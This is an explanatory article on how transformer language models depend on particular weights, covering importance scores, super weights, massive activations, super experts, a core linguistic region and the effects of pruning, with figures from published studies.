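# General and task-specific weights in transformer language models

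## What it means for a weight to have a role

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network and store what it learns in training. Engineers have known since at least 1990 that they can delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance. It is much less clear whether the weights that do matter are specialized, with some used in nearly everything a model does and others used mainly for arithmetic, Russian, or the capitals of Europe. The answer matters to developers who want to train a model further without damaging its existing abilities. It depends a good deal on what counts as a weight having a role.

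### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A final matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

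A layer has an attention half and a feed-forward half. The attention half consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one position in the text to another. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can set one head's output to zero without changing the others in the same layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.

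The feed-forward half works on each position separately. In the common design known as SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists for the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models, it has three matrices, the up-, gate- and down-projections:

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron consists of one column of the up-projection, the same column of the gate-projection and the matching row of the down-projection. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the roles of these three weight vectors. Two detect directions in the residual stream, and the third determines what the neuron adds to it. The neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can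 add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

Some models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, most of the weights are unused for any given token. Heads, neurons, layers and experts are all components, meaning named groups of weights.

Pretraining gives the weights most of their values by training the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Both SFT and RL can change every weight. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers, leaves the original matrix W fixed and learns a correction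 ΔW = (α/r)BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, r is their small shared dimension (the rank), and α is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA learns about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A matrix can also be split into pieces that don't correspond to individual weights. A singular value decomposition writes W as a sum, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which each piece takes the part of the input along one direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ and produces output along a direction u. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The pieces with the largest σ show which patterns the matrix amplifies most. Each piece generally contributes to every entry of the matrix, so deleting one generally changes all the weights instead of removing a single weight.

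### Importance, specialisation and change

When someone calls a weight important, they may mean that the model as a whole depends on it, that one task depends on it more than others do, or that training has changed it a lot. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the other two.

A language model depends far more on some weights than on others. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, estimated how strongly the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would respond to a small change in individual weights of Llama 2 7B. In the matrix they plotted, 99% of weights scored below 0.1 and a handful scored between 5 and 30. They also selected the top 1/256 of weights using web text, then again using Wikipedia articles. The two selections overlapped by 60 to 86%, depending on the model, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance. This is good evidence that some weights matter for English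 prose in general. The comparison did not include mathematics or Russian, so it does not show whether those depend on different weights.

Showing that a weight is specialised requires measuring its effect on at least two tasks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, call an attention head task-specific if removing it causes a substantial drop in performance on one task and hardly affects unrelated ones. A head whose removal severely harms performance on every task does not meet this definition, even if the model depends on it heavily.

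How much a weight changes during training is also different from how much tasks depend on it. A weight that every task depends on may already have a good value, so fine-tuning need not change it. Another weight may change a lot because the loss is almost flat in its direction, so there is almost no gradient to push it back.

"General capability" here means what many tasks need, such as fluent language. It is measured by perplexity on ordinary text (how badly the model predicts it; lower is better) or by a broad set of benchmarks. Benchmark averages often mix it with factual recall, which is answering from facts stored in the weights with no help from the prompt. In two small Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head reduced accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and a test of hazardous scientific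 knowledge. The average over three other benchmarks of language and reasoning held up. Bair and colleagues suspect the head has to do with the question format as much as with knowledge. In the rest of their study, MMLU is one of the four tests averaged into the "general" score, so the collapse on one kind of test would have looked like a moderate general decline.

### Importance scores

The obvious way to score a weight is to set it to zero and see how much the loss changes. For a model with seven billion weights that takes seven billion evaluations, so researchers estimate the change from the shape of the loss around the current weights. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight θ (its gradient) and h the curvature, then removing the weight changes the loss by roughly

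L(0) − L(θ) ≈ −gθ + ½hθ²

Dropping the curvature term leaves the first-order score |gθ|, the absolute value of gradient times weight. This score takes little extra computation because training already computes the gradients. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used it to identify about 1% of Llama 2's weights as a "core linguistic region".

The first-order score can be zero for a weight that matters, because it depends on how far the weight is from the value that minimizes the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as L = ½h(θ − θ∗)², which is lowest at θ∗. The slope is h(θ − θ∗), so once training has brought θ to θ∗, both the slope and the score are zero. Yet setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by ½hθ∗², which is 0.5 when h = 4 and θ∗ = 0.5. If training stops slightly early, at θ = 0.55, the slope is 0.2 and the score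 is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, but setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.495.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla took the opposite approach: they assumed a fully trained network, dropped the slope and kept ½hθ² as the "saliency" of each weight, which is exact for the bowl above.

Researchers use |gθ| partly because the slope is zero only on average. If one training example pulls a weight up with gradient +1 and another pulls it down with gradient −1, the mean gradient is 0 but the mean squared gradient is 1. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares the product of gradient and weight on each batch of data before averaging, and Zhang and colleagues add up absolute values over the course of further training, so opposing gradients do not cancel. *MoreauPruner* (2024) gives another reason, taken from earlier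 pruning work, which is that the calibration data (the text used for scoring) usually lie outside the training data, where the average slope need not be zero either. Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation above 93% between their scores and a reliable estimate of true importance, but they scored whole filters in image classifiers, not single weights in a language model. A first-order score can therefore be useful, but what it measures depends on the calibration text and the method of averaging.

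Another common score is the diagonal Fisher information, F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) defines it as the squared gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions for each input. On its own, F measures how much the model's predictions would shift if the weight changed slightly. For a well-fitted model, F also approximates the curvature h, so ½Fθ² estimates how much the loss would increase if the weight were removed. The score is called "diagonal" because it treats each weight separately. K-FAC, a more elaborate approximation, keeps some of the interactions between weights.

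Implementations of F vary. Many use the correct answers in place of the model's own predictions. The most common code also averages the gradients of a batch before squaring, so the +1 and −1 in the example above cancel to zero. Van de Ven compared the versions in a method that uses F to preserve a network's performance on old tasks while it learns new ones. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, the exact computation gave 84.9% accuracy and the batched one 83.4%, against 69.5% with no protection. The exact and batched versions differed little in accuracy, but on an easier benchmark they needed penalty settings that differed by orders of magnitude, so raw Fisher values are not comparable across papers.

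Magnitude, the absolute size of the weight, is the easiest measure to compute, but removing a large weight can do less harm than removing a small one. In a second bowl, with h = 0.01 and θ∗ = 2, the weight is four times as large as the earlier one, but removing it raises the loss by 0.02 instead of 0.5. Le Cun and colleagues saw the same thing in a network that classified handwritten digits, where deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size.

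*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines a weakness that affects all of these scores, though the exact one only partly. If a head's query weights are multiplied by c and its key weights are divided by c, the model's outputs stay the same, because attention depends only on the product of the two. But the query gradients shrink by a factor of c and the key gradients grow by the same factor. Kim proved that such rescalings can put a model's heads in any order of raw gradient size. In the most extreme test, two copies of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions. Each then had 22 heads pruned by gradient ranking, and the two sets of removed heads differed in four. One pruned copy scored 94.8% and the other 50.9%, which is about chance.

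Rescaling weights by c and 1/c changes their magnitude and diagonal Fisher values, but not gradient times weight or ½Fθ², because the factors cancel. Rotations are a bigger problem because they also change the effect of deleting a single weight. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix connected to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in those matrices. Deleting the weight in row 12, column 40 would then have a different effect, even if measured exactly, while deleting a whole head would have the same effect in either version. This is a reason to trust claims about heads more than claims about single weights, unless the latter come with a test of what happens when those weights are removed.

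### What removal can establish

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries, and since the 1950s they have relied on a pattern called double dissociation. The numbers below are invented.

| | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 80% |
| Component A removed | 35% | 78% |
| Component B removed | 79% | 40% |

A difference in fragility between the two tasks can't explain both rows. It could explain the row for A alone, since any damage might show up first in arithmetic, where one wrong digit ruins an answer. But removing B ruins translation and spares arithmetic.

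The table supports the conclusion that arithmetic relies on A more than translation does, and translation on B more than arithmetic does. It doesn't follow that A is the arithmetic module and B the translation module. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a small neural network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meaning, with two sets of connections, feed-forward and recurrent. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more, a textbook double dissociation. But the network used both sets for both kinds of word. The recurrent connections helped concrete words more because those words had more semantic features.

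*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models in something close to its clinical form, scoring damaged models with a test battery derived from the study of aphasia. It finds that attention damage and feed-forward damage produce different profiles of symptoms. These symptoms combine quite differently than they do in human patients, so the names of brain areas do not apply to parts of the models.

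A component is *necessary* for a task if removing it ruins the task, *sufficient* if the task survives with little else left in the model, and *specific* if removing it leaves other tasks alone. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for every task, so it isn't specific to any of them. The task-specific heads of Bair and colleagues are necessary but not sufficient, because the models did poorly when they kept those heads and disabled most of the others. Removing components one at a time can fail to reveal that they are necessary. If two heads do the same job, the task survives the removal of either one but not both. Le Cun and colleagues found that the sum of the individual weights' saliencies matched the true damage only until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that, the damage exceeded the prediction, partly because the sum ignores interactions between weights.

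Removing randomly chosen weights also harms a network. Removing a selected set is therefore evidence that those weights have a particular role only if it does much more harm than removing the same number of random weights from the same matrices. Zhang and colleagues compared removing the highest-scoring 3% of weights in each matrix, the lowest-scoring 3%, and a random 3%. In the smaller of their two models, random removal raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to 7.9, while removing the lowest-scoring weights left it unchanged.

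A subtler problem is that a component can look selective by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explains them as the tails of a bell curve. If such a network is damaged many times, some cases will look selective. Similarly, if removing a head from a language model changed a benchmark score purely by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of 1,024 heads would still show a drop of about 10 points. A researcher who picked that head and reported that drop would be reporting noise. Researchers can avoid this by choosing components on one set of questions and measuring the damage on another.

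### Several functions in one weight

Often a component cannot belong to just one task, although the argument so far has assumed that it could in principle. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

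*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect in small networks trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference is tolerable.

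These networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and the paper says it is unclear how far the results carry over to real models. If they do, general and specific abilities would tend to be represented differently, because features in constant use would tend to get directions of their own, while rare ones, such as a fact about a minor town, would share directions.

Sharing also distorts removal experiments, as the pentagon shows. Suppose feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis and feature 2 lies at 72 degrees to it. Deleting the horizontal coordinate removes feature 1 completely and leaves feature 2 with 90% of its strength. Deleting the vertical coordinate leaves feature 1 untouched and reduces feature 2 to 10%. The two coordinates carry five features between them, but these results look like a double dissociation, with each coordinate devoted to one feature. The first deletion also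 removes about two thirds of the strength of two other features. Choosing a better direction to delete would not help, because five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, and any deletion that removes one feature completely also weakens the other four.

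## Weights whose removal breaks every ability

Superposition makes it hard to assign a weight to one task, but a few weights are needed for nearly every task. When researchers set them to zero, the model can no longer write a sentence in any language. These weights may store general capability, or they may only keep the numbers inside the network in a range that the other weights can work with. In the second case, they would contain nothing about grammar or reasoning. Setting them to zero can't distinguish the two explanations, because every ability would fail either way. Replacing the lost signal with a constant, or testing what information remains in the damaged model, is more informative.

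### A single weight

The most extreme case is a single weight among the seven billion in the original Llama 7B. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set it to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

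They call the number a super weight. It belongs to the down-projection of an early feed-forward block, the third in this model. Each output of a down-projection is a sum over all the neurons in the block,

y_j = Σ_k W_jk a_k

where a_k is the activation of neuron k and W_jk is the weight that connects it to dimension j of the residual stream. In Llama 7B, the up- and gate-projections give neuron 7,003 an unusually large activation, and the super weight connects that neuron to dimension 3,968. Both factors are far larger than the rest, so their product makes up almost the whole sum. The block adds this huge value to the residual stream. Later layers add comparatively little to the same dimension, so the value persists through most of the network at nearly the same size. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation, and zeroing the super weight reduced it by 75%.

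This mechanism can also be used to find super weights without test data. Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through a model, looked for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection spiked, and got the weight's two coordinates from the positions of the spikes. They zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the large activations had mostly gone. Most models had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had super weights at the same coordinates as the pretrained versions.

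The damaged model falls back on common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama 7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%, as one would expect if the model could no longer use the context. The missing weight could hardly have stored the lost abilities itself, since a 16-bit weight holds at most 16 bits of information.

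### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had described these large values earlier the same year, and its experiments come closest to explaining what the values do. In Llama 2 13B, two entries of the residual stream at the first token of any text are near −1,278 and −788, while a typical entry has a size of about 0.4. The two entries vary little between texts, with standard deviations of 15 and 8 across 100 texts. Setting both to zero in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88 and average accuracy on five benchmarks at 71.9%. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

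A value that can be the same for every text carries no information about the text. It acts as a bias, a constant that the network adds to whatever it computes. Removing it can still do great harm, and normalisation is one likely reason. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a Llama model divides the residual-stream vector by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. In the 13B model the vector has 5,120 entries, and the two massive ones alone give it a root mean square of about 21. An ordinary entry of 0.4 becomes 0.019 after the division. If the other entries have a root mean square of 1, zeroing the massive pair turns that 0.019 into 0.4 and makes every other ordinary dimension at that token about 21 times larger too.

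The disturbance can then spread through attention. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the current token and the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the few tokens that have them. Those tokens contribute nearly the same thing at every position, so the head in effect adds a constant. If these tokens stop attracting attention, their share goes to other tokens, and the head mixes in content that would otherwise have received little attention.

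Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to supply the constant directly. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. A model of this size therefore does not need the huge values if its design provides the constant another way. They did not repeat the test on a larger model.

The constant explains only part of the effect of a super weight. Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight in Llama 7B and then restored the super activation. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. The 42% may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The recovery on the other five benchmarks is about 31%. Some of the remaining damage may come from tokens without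 massive activations, because the super weight affects its dimension at every token.

### Replication in other models

Yu and colleagues located super weights from a single prompt, so other texts might have given different ones. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) checked this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by running 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every passage. They also zeroed super weights at the original coordinates in five models. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

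| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, before → after | ARC-Easy accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8% → 25.1% |

A larger rise in perplexity does not necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, while Phi-3-mini had a much smaller rise and lost most of its accuracy. The test compares four fixed answers to each question and counts the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. If removing the weights makes all four far less likely but does not change their ranking, the score stays the same.

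Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's smaller loss of accuracy to its size, but size can't be the full explanation, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large and fell to the level of guessing. Removing two weights may not have been enough, since Yu and colleagues had listed four for OLMo-7B. Whatever the reason, a model that gets 60% of these questions right must still have much of the knowledge and language understanding that they require, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two weights stored general capability.

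Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections of each of five other models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. They found that perplexity and accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that super weights are not universal. These results refute the idea that one can find super weights by looking for large ones, which Yu and colleagues' comparison with 7,000 large weights had already made doubtful. The five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search for activation spikes, a method they acknowledge may find critical weights that a ranking by size misses.

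There is direct evidence that some of these models have a very small critical part. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They added noise to the input 100 times and ranked each neuron, meaning a single output of one of the model's matrices, by how much its value changed. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of down-projections near the start or end of the network, so each of these is one number that a block adds to the residual stream.

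Zeroing between 3 and 45 such outputs was enough to raise perplexity sharply. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing four raised it from 17.7 to 1.6 million. In Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, one of the models in which removing the largest weights had no effect, zeroing eleven raised it from 12.4 to 401. In Qwen2.5 32B, perplexity reached only 101 after 45 were zeroed, which is too low to call a collapse.

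The four outputs in Llama 3.2 1B can largely substitute for one another. Perplexity stayed below 25 when any three of them were set to zero. In such a model, zeroing one or two critical weights may have little effect. It is therefore possible that only some models have a single super weight and that very small critical sets are common.

Some of the collapses look more like corrupted signals than missing knowledge. Gemma 7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a model that knew nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. After Qin and colleagues zeroed three outputs, Gemma's perplexity was 6 × 10²¹, which means it typically gave the correct token a far lower probability than a uniform guess would. In three models with 70 billion weights or more, accuracy on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. One of these was GPQA, a science test with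 four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, so it can't show whether the underlying knowledge survived.

Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out a rounding problem but not outliers, since a massive activation is just as large in 64 bits. Better evidence is that zeroing the 1,000 outputs with the largest activations did much less harm than zeroing the critical ones. If the critical outputs were simply the largest, ranking by activation size should have found them, although averaging over many tokens could hide a value that is huge at only one of them.

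### Super experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the massive activations come from a few experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced them in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 3 of its 6,144 experts, one in each of three successive early layers. The router sends the first token of a text to these experts with exceptionally high scores, and each expert makes the activation larger. Skipping all three eliminated the massive activations and cut later tokens' attention to the first token by about 90%. Skipping three random experts in the same layers barely changed the model's performance.

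The harm depended strongly on the kind of test. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% on ARC-Easy, but from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy on the harder Math-500 fell from 88% to 1.4%. Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but reduced its Math-500 score from 97.6% to 4%. The damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

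OLMo-7B had the reverse pattern. Its perplexity was ruined, but its score on multiple-choice questions was fair. Neither measure alone is enough to show that every ability is gone.

The damage to mathematical reasoning that Su and colleagues emphasise does not show that super experts specialise in mathematics, because a general fault would also do more harm in long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer has a 99% chance of avoiding this and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. Without their super experts, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning mode of Qwen3 also scored zero on programming tests, which fits this explanation.

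### Cherry parameters

Quantization can also reveal which weights a model depends on. It stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values, and rounding some weights harms the model much more than rounding others. Cui and Wang call these sensitive weights cherry parameters. They kept 1/256 of the weights in each matrix at 16 bits, rounded the rest to 3 bits and trained the model to adapt. Llama 2 7B then had a perplexity of 7.39 on web text, compared with 6.97 before quantization. The same procedure without protecting any weights gave 9.25, so protecting 0.4% of the weights prevented about four fifths of the increase. Rounding to 4 bits did less harm: perplexity was 7.07 with protection and 7.29 without it.

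Other quantization methods protect super weights even though they weren't designed to. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ multiplies Llama 7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, and that SqueezeLLM keeps it at high precision.

A weight can be sensitive to rounding simply because it multiplies a large number. In the down-projection, the gradient for W_jk is the gradient for the output y_j times the activation a_k. Cui and Wang's score is the average of the squared gradient, so if one input is ten times larger than another, the weights that multiply it score 100 times higher, other things being equal. For quantization, Cui and Wang selected 16 of the 4,096 columns in each matrix, and all the weights in a column multiply the same input. Their results are good evidence that these weights need precise values, but large inputs could explain that as well as stored knowledge could.

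### The core linguistic region

The argument from 16 bits does not apply to larger sets of weights. The core linguistic region that Zhang and colleagues described in Llama 2 7B is 1 per cent of the model, or about 70 million weights, which could store a great deal. To find weights that all languages need, as distinct from those that matter mainly for one, they trained the model further on 100,000 texts in each of six languages (Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese) and added up each weight's first-order score across the six.

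Removing weights at random had done little harm, but removing the highest-scoring 3% in each matrix raised perplexity on Arabic to 127,208. Perplexity also passed 40,000 on Italian and Japanese, which were not used to score the weights. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so these results are again worse than guessing uniformly among them.

An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), instead selected the weights that changed least, relative to their original values, during training on the six languages. Disturbing 3% of the model's weights, chosen this way, ruined its performance in all 30 languages tested. This rule favours weights that were large to begin with. Gradient times weight does too, so the two regions may well overlap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowledge may lie outside the region,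 since training Llama on over 100 billion more tokens did not improve its score on a Chinese exam. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not involve removing any weights.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the damaged model could recover. They zeroed the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B, which destroyed both its Chinese and its English, and then trained it on Chinese alone. When the zeroed weights were free to change, training on 2,000 Chinese texts brought perplexity back to 6.05 on Chinese and 14.4 on English. The recovery was practically complete, since a model with the bottom 1% zeroed instead had scored 6.45 and 14.0 before any retraining. When the zeroed weights had to stay at zero, the same 2,000 texts left perplexity at 674 on Chinese and 158,431 on English. After 50,000 texts, it had fallen to 9.1 on Chinese but was still 12,455 on English.

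Zhang and colleagues conclude that the region holds linguistic competence that languages share. They think a model that has to rebuild this competence elsewhere learns a version biased towards Chinese. But 2,000 Chinese texts can't teach a model English. Its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights, unusable until the missing part worked again. That part could have been a set of shared grammatical rules, but then the model would have rebuilt them from very little data. A simple adjustment of scale would explain the fast recovery better. The slow recovery with the weights held at zero fits both explanations, because the other weights had to change a lot to compensate, and changes that help Chinese can damage English.

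Some weights in the region clearly affect scale. In the 13B model, Zhang and colleagues reset one normalisation weight in the first layer, at dimension 2,100, to its value before training, which raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Multiplying the trained weight by 4 gave a perplexity of 258, and multiplying it by 10 gave 4,363. Altering the weights at dimensions 2,800 and 4,200 had no noticeable effect. The harm from multiplying the weight must come from a signal of the wrong size, because multiplication does not erase anything the weight stores. Super weights are also sensitive to changes short of removal. Subramanian and colleagues found that training only these weights reduces accuracy to the level of guessing.

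Sun and colleagues found this model's massive activations in two dimensions, 2,100 and 4,743. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for the model feeds dimension 4,743. When Zhang and colleagues put random values into one dimension at a time, these two did by far the most damage.

If these two outlier dimensions fully explained the collapse, sparing them should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the most important dimensions from the attention matrices and down-projections of every layer of the 13B model, either including the outliers or leaving them intact.

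| Dimensions removed | Perplexity, outliers included | Perplexity, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 |
| 10 | 62,580 | 513,998 |

Sparing the outliers delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Removing ten random dimensions raised perplexity only to 7.0, so the other dimensions in the region matter too. When Zhang and colleagues removed ten dimensions from the feed-forward matrices alone, perplexity reached 524,868 with the outliers included and 45 with them spared. When they removed ten from the attention matrices alone, perplexity was about 120 whether or not they spared the outliers.

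The feed-forward damage therefore comes mostly from the dimensions with massive activations, as the scale explanation predicts, but the attention damage does not. The attention result is the best evidence that the region does more than maintain those activations. The remaining dimensions could carry grammatical information that every language needs, or further values that barely change from text to text. Replacing each dimension's contribution with its average, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations, would help distinguish these possibilities. Perplexity should return to normal if the contribution is nearly constant and stay high if it depends on the text.

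## Which abilities fail first as more weights are removed

Pruning deletes a large share of a model's weights, often half, to make the model smaller or faster. It starts with the weights that seem to matter least, because a model can keep most of its abilities after losing billions of weights but collapse after losing a single critical one. Some abilities survive pruning much better than others. If one fails when 30% of the weights are gone and another lasts until 60%, the first seems to depend more on the weights ranked as less important. Several studies have compared factual recall and reasoning in this way, and they disagree about which fails first.

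### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply. Two newer methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, run calibration text through the model and try to keep the output of each matrix close to what it was. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, set out the formulas. Wanda scores each weight as

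S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the calibration text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 with an input of size 2 scores only 2, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same ranking from the ½hθ² rule of *Optimal Brain Damage*, with the mean squared input standing in for the curvature h. This is a rough substitute, because it reflects the damage to one matrix's output and not to the model's final predictions.

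SparseGPT uses the score

S_ij = W_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj, with H = XXᵀ

The matrix H records how the inputs vary together. A weight scores low if the other inputs largely predict its input, because their weights can then be adjusted to compensate for its removal. SparseGPT makes this adjustment. If two inputs are nearly always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, it can delete the first weight and raise the second to 0.8 with almost no change in the output. Wanda only deletes weights, so its results are easier to interpret as the effect of removing them.

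Other methods remove whole layers. A model can still run without one, because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these methods. ShortGPT removes the layers that change the residual stream least, reverse-order pruning removes the deepest ones, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers. Bulk removal can also target experts or, in curvature-based methods, directions in weight space.

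### Recalling facts and using the prompt

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared how removing weights affects a model's ability to recall facts and its ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, using SparseGPT. For each task, they recorded the highest sparsity (share of weights removed) at which the models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

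| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions without evidence | Weights | 30–40% |
| Questions with evidence in the prompt | Prompt or weights | 50–60% |
| Questions with evidence that contradicts the real answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Classifying lists of numbers from 32 examples | Prompt | 60–70% |

Models tolerated more pruning on tasks that depended less on stored facts. Jin and colleagues made one classification task so hard that the unpruned models could barely learn it, and performance on it still withstood heavy pruning, so the ease of the classification tasks does not fully explain the pattern.

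Factual recall may fail before prompt use only because it is more fragile, so these results do not show that the two abilities depend on different weights. Ruling out this explanation would take a double dissociation, in which a second way of removing weights made prompt use fail first.

The same study also compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. On questions without evidence, accuracy fell by more than 5% between the 30-billion-weight model and the 13-billion one. With evidence in the prompt, even the 6.7-billion model stayed within 5%. The abilities declined in the same order as when weights are removed, although the smaller models had not been pruned. The order may therefore depend on how many weights each task needs rather than which ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes proportionally more weights, while learning from examples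 may need only one general procedure.

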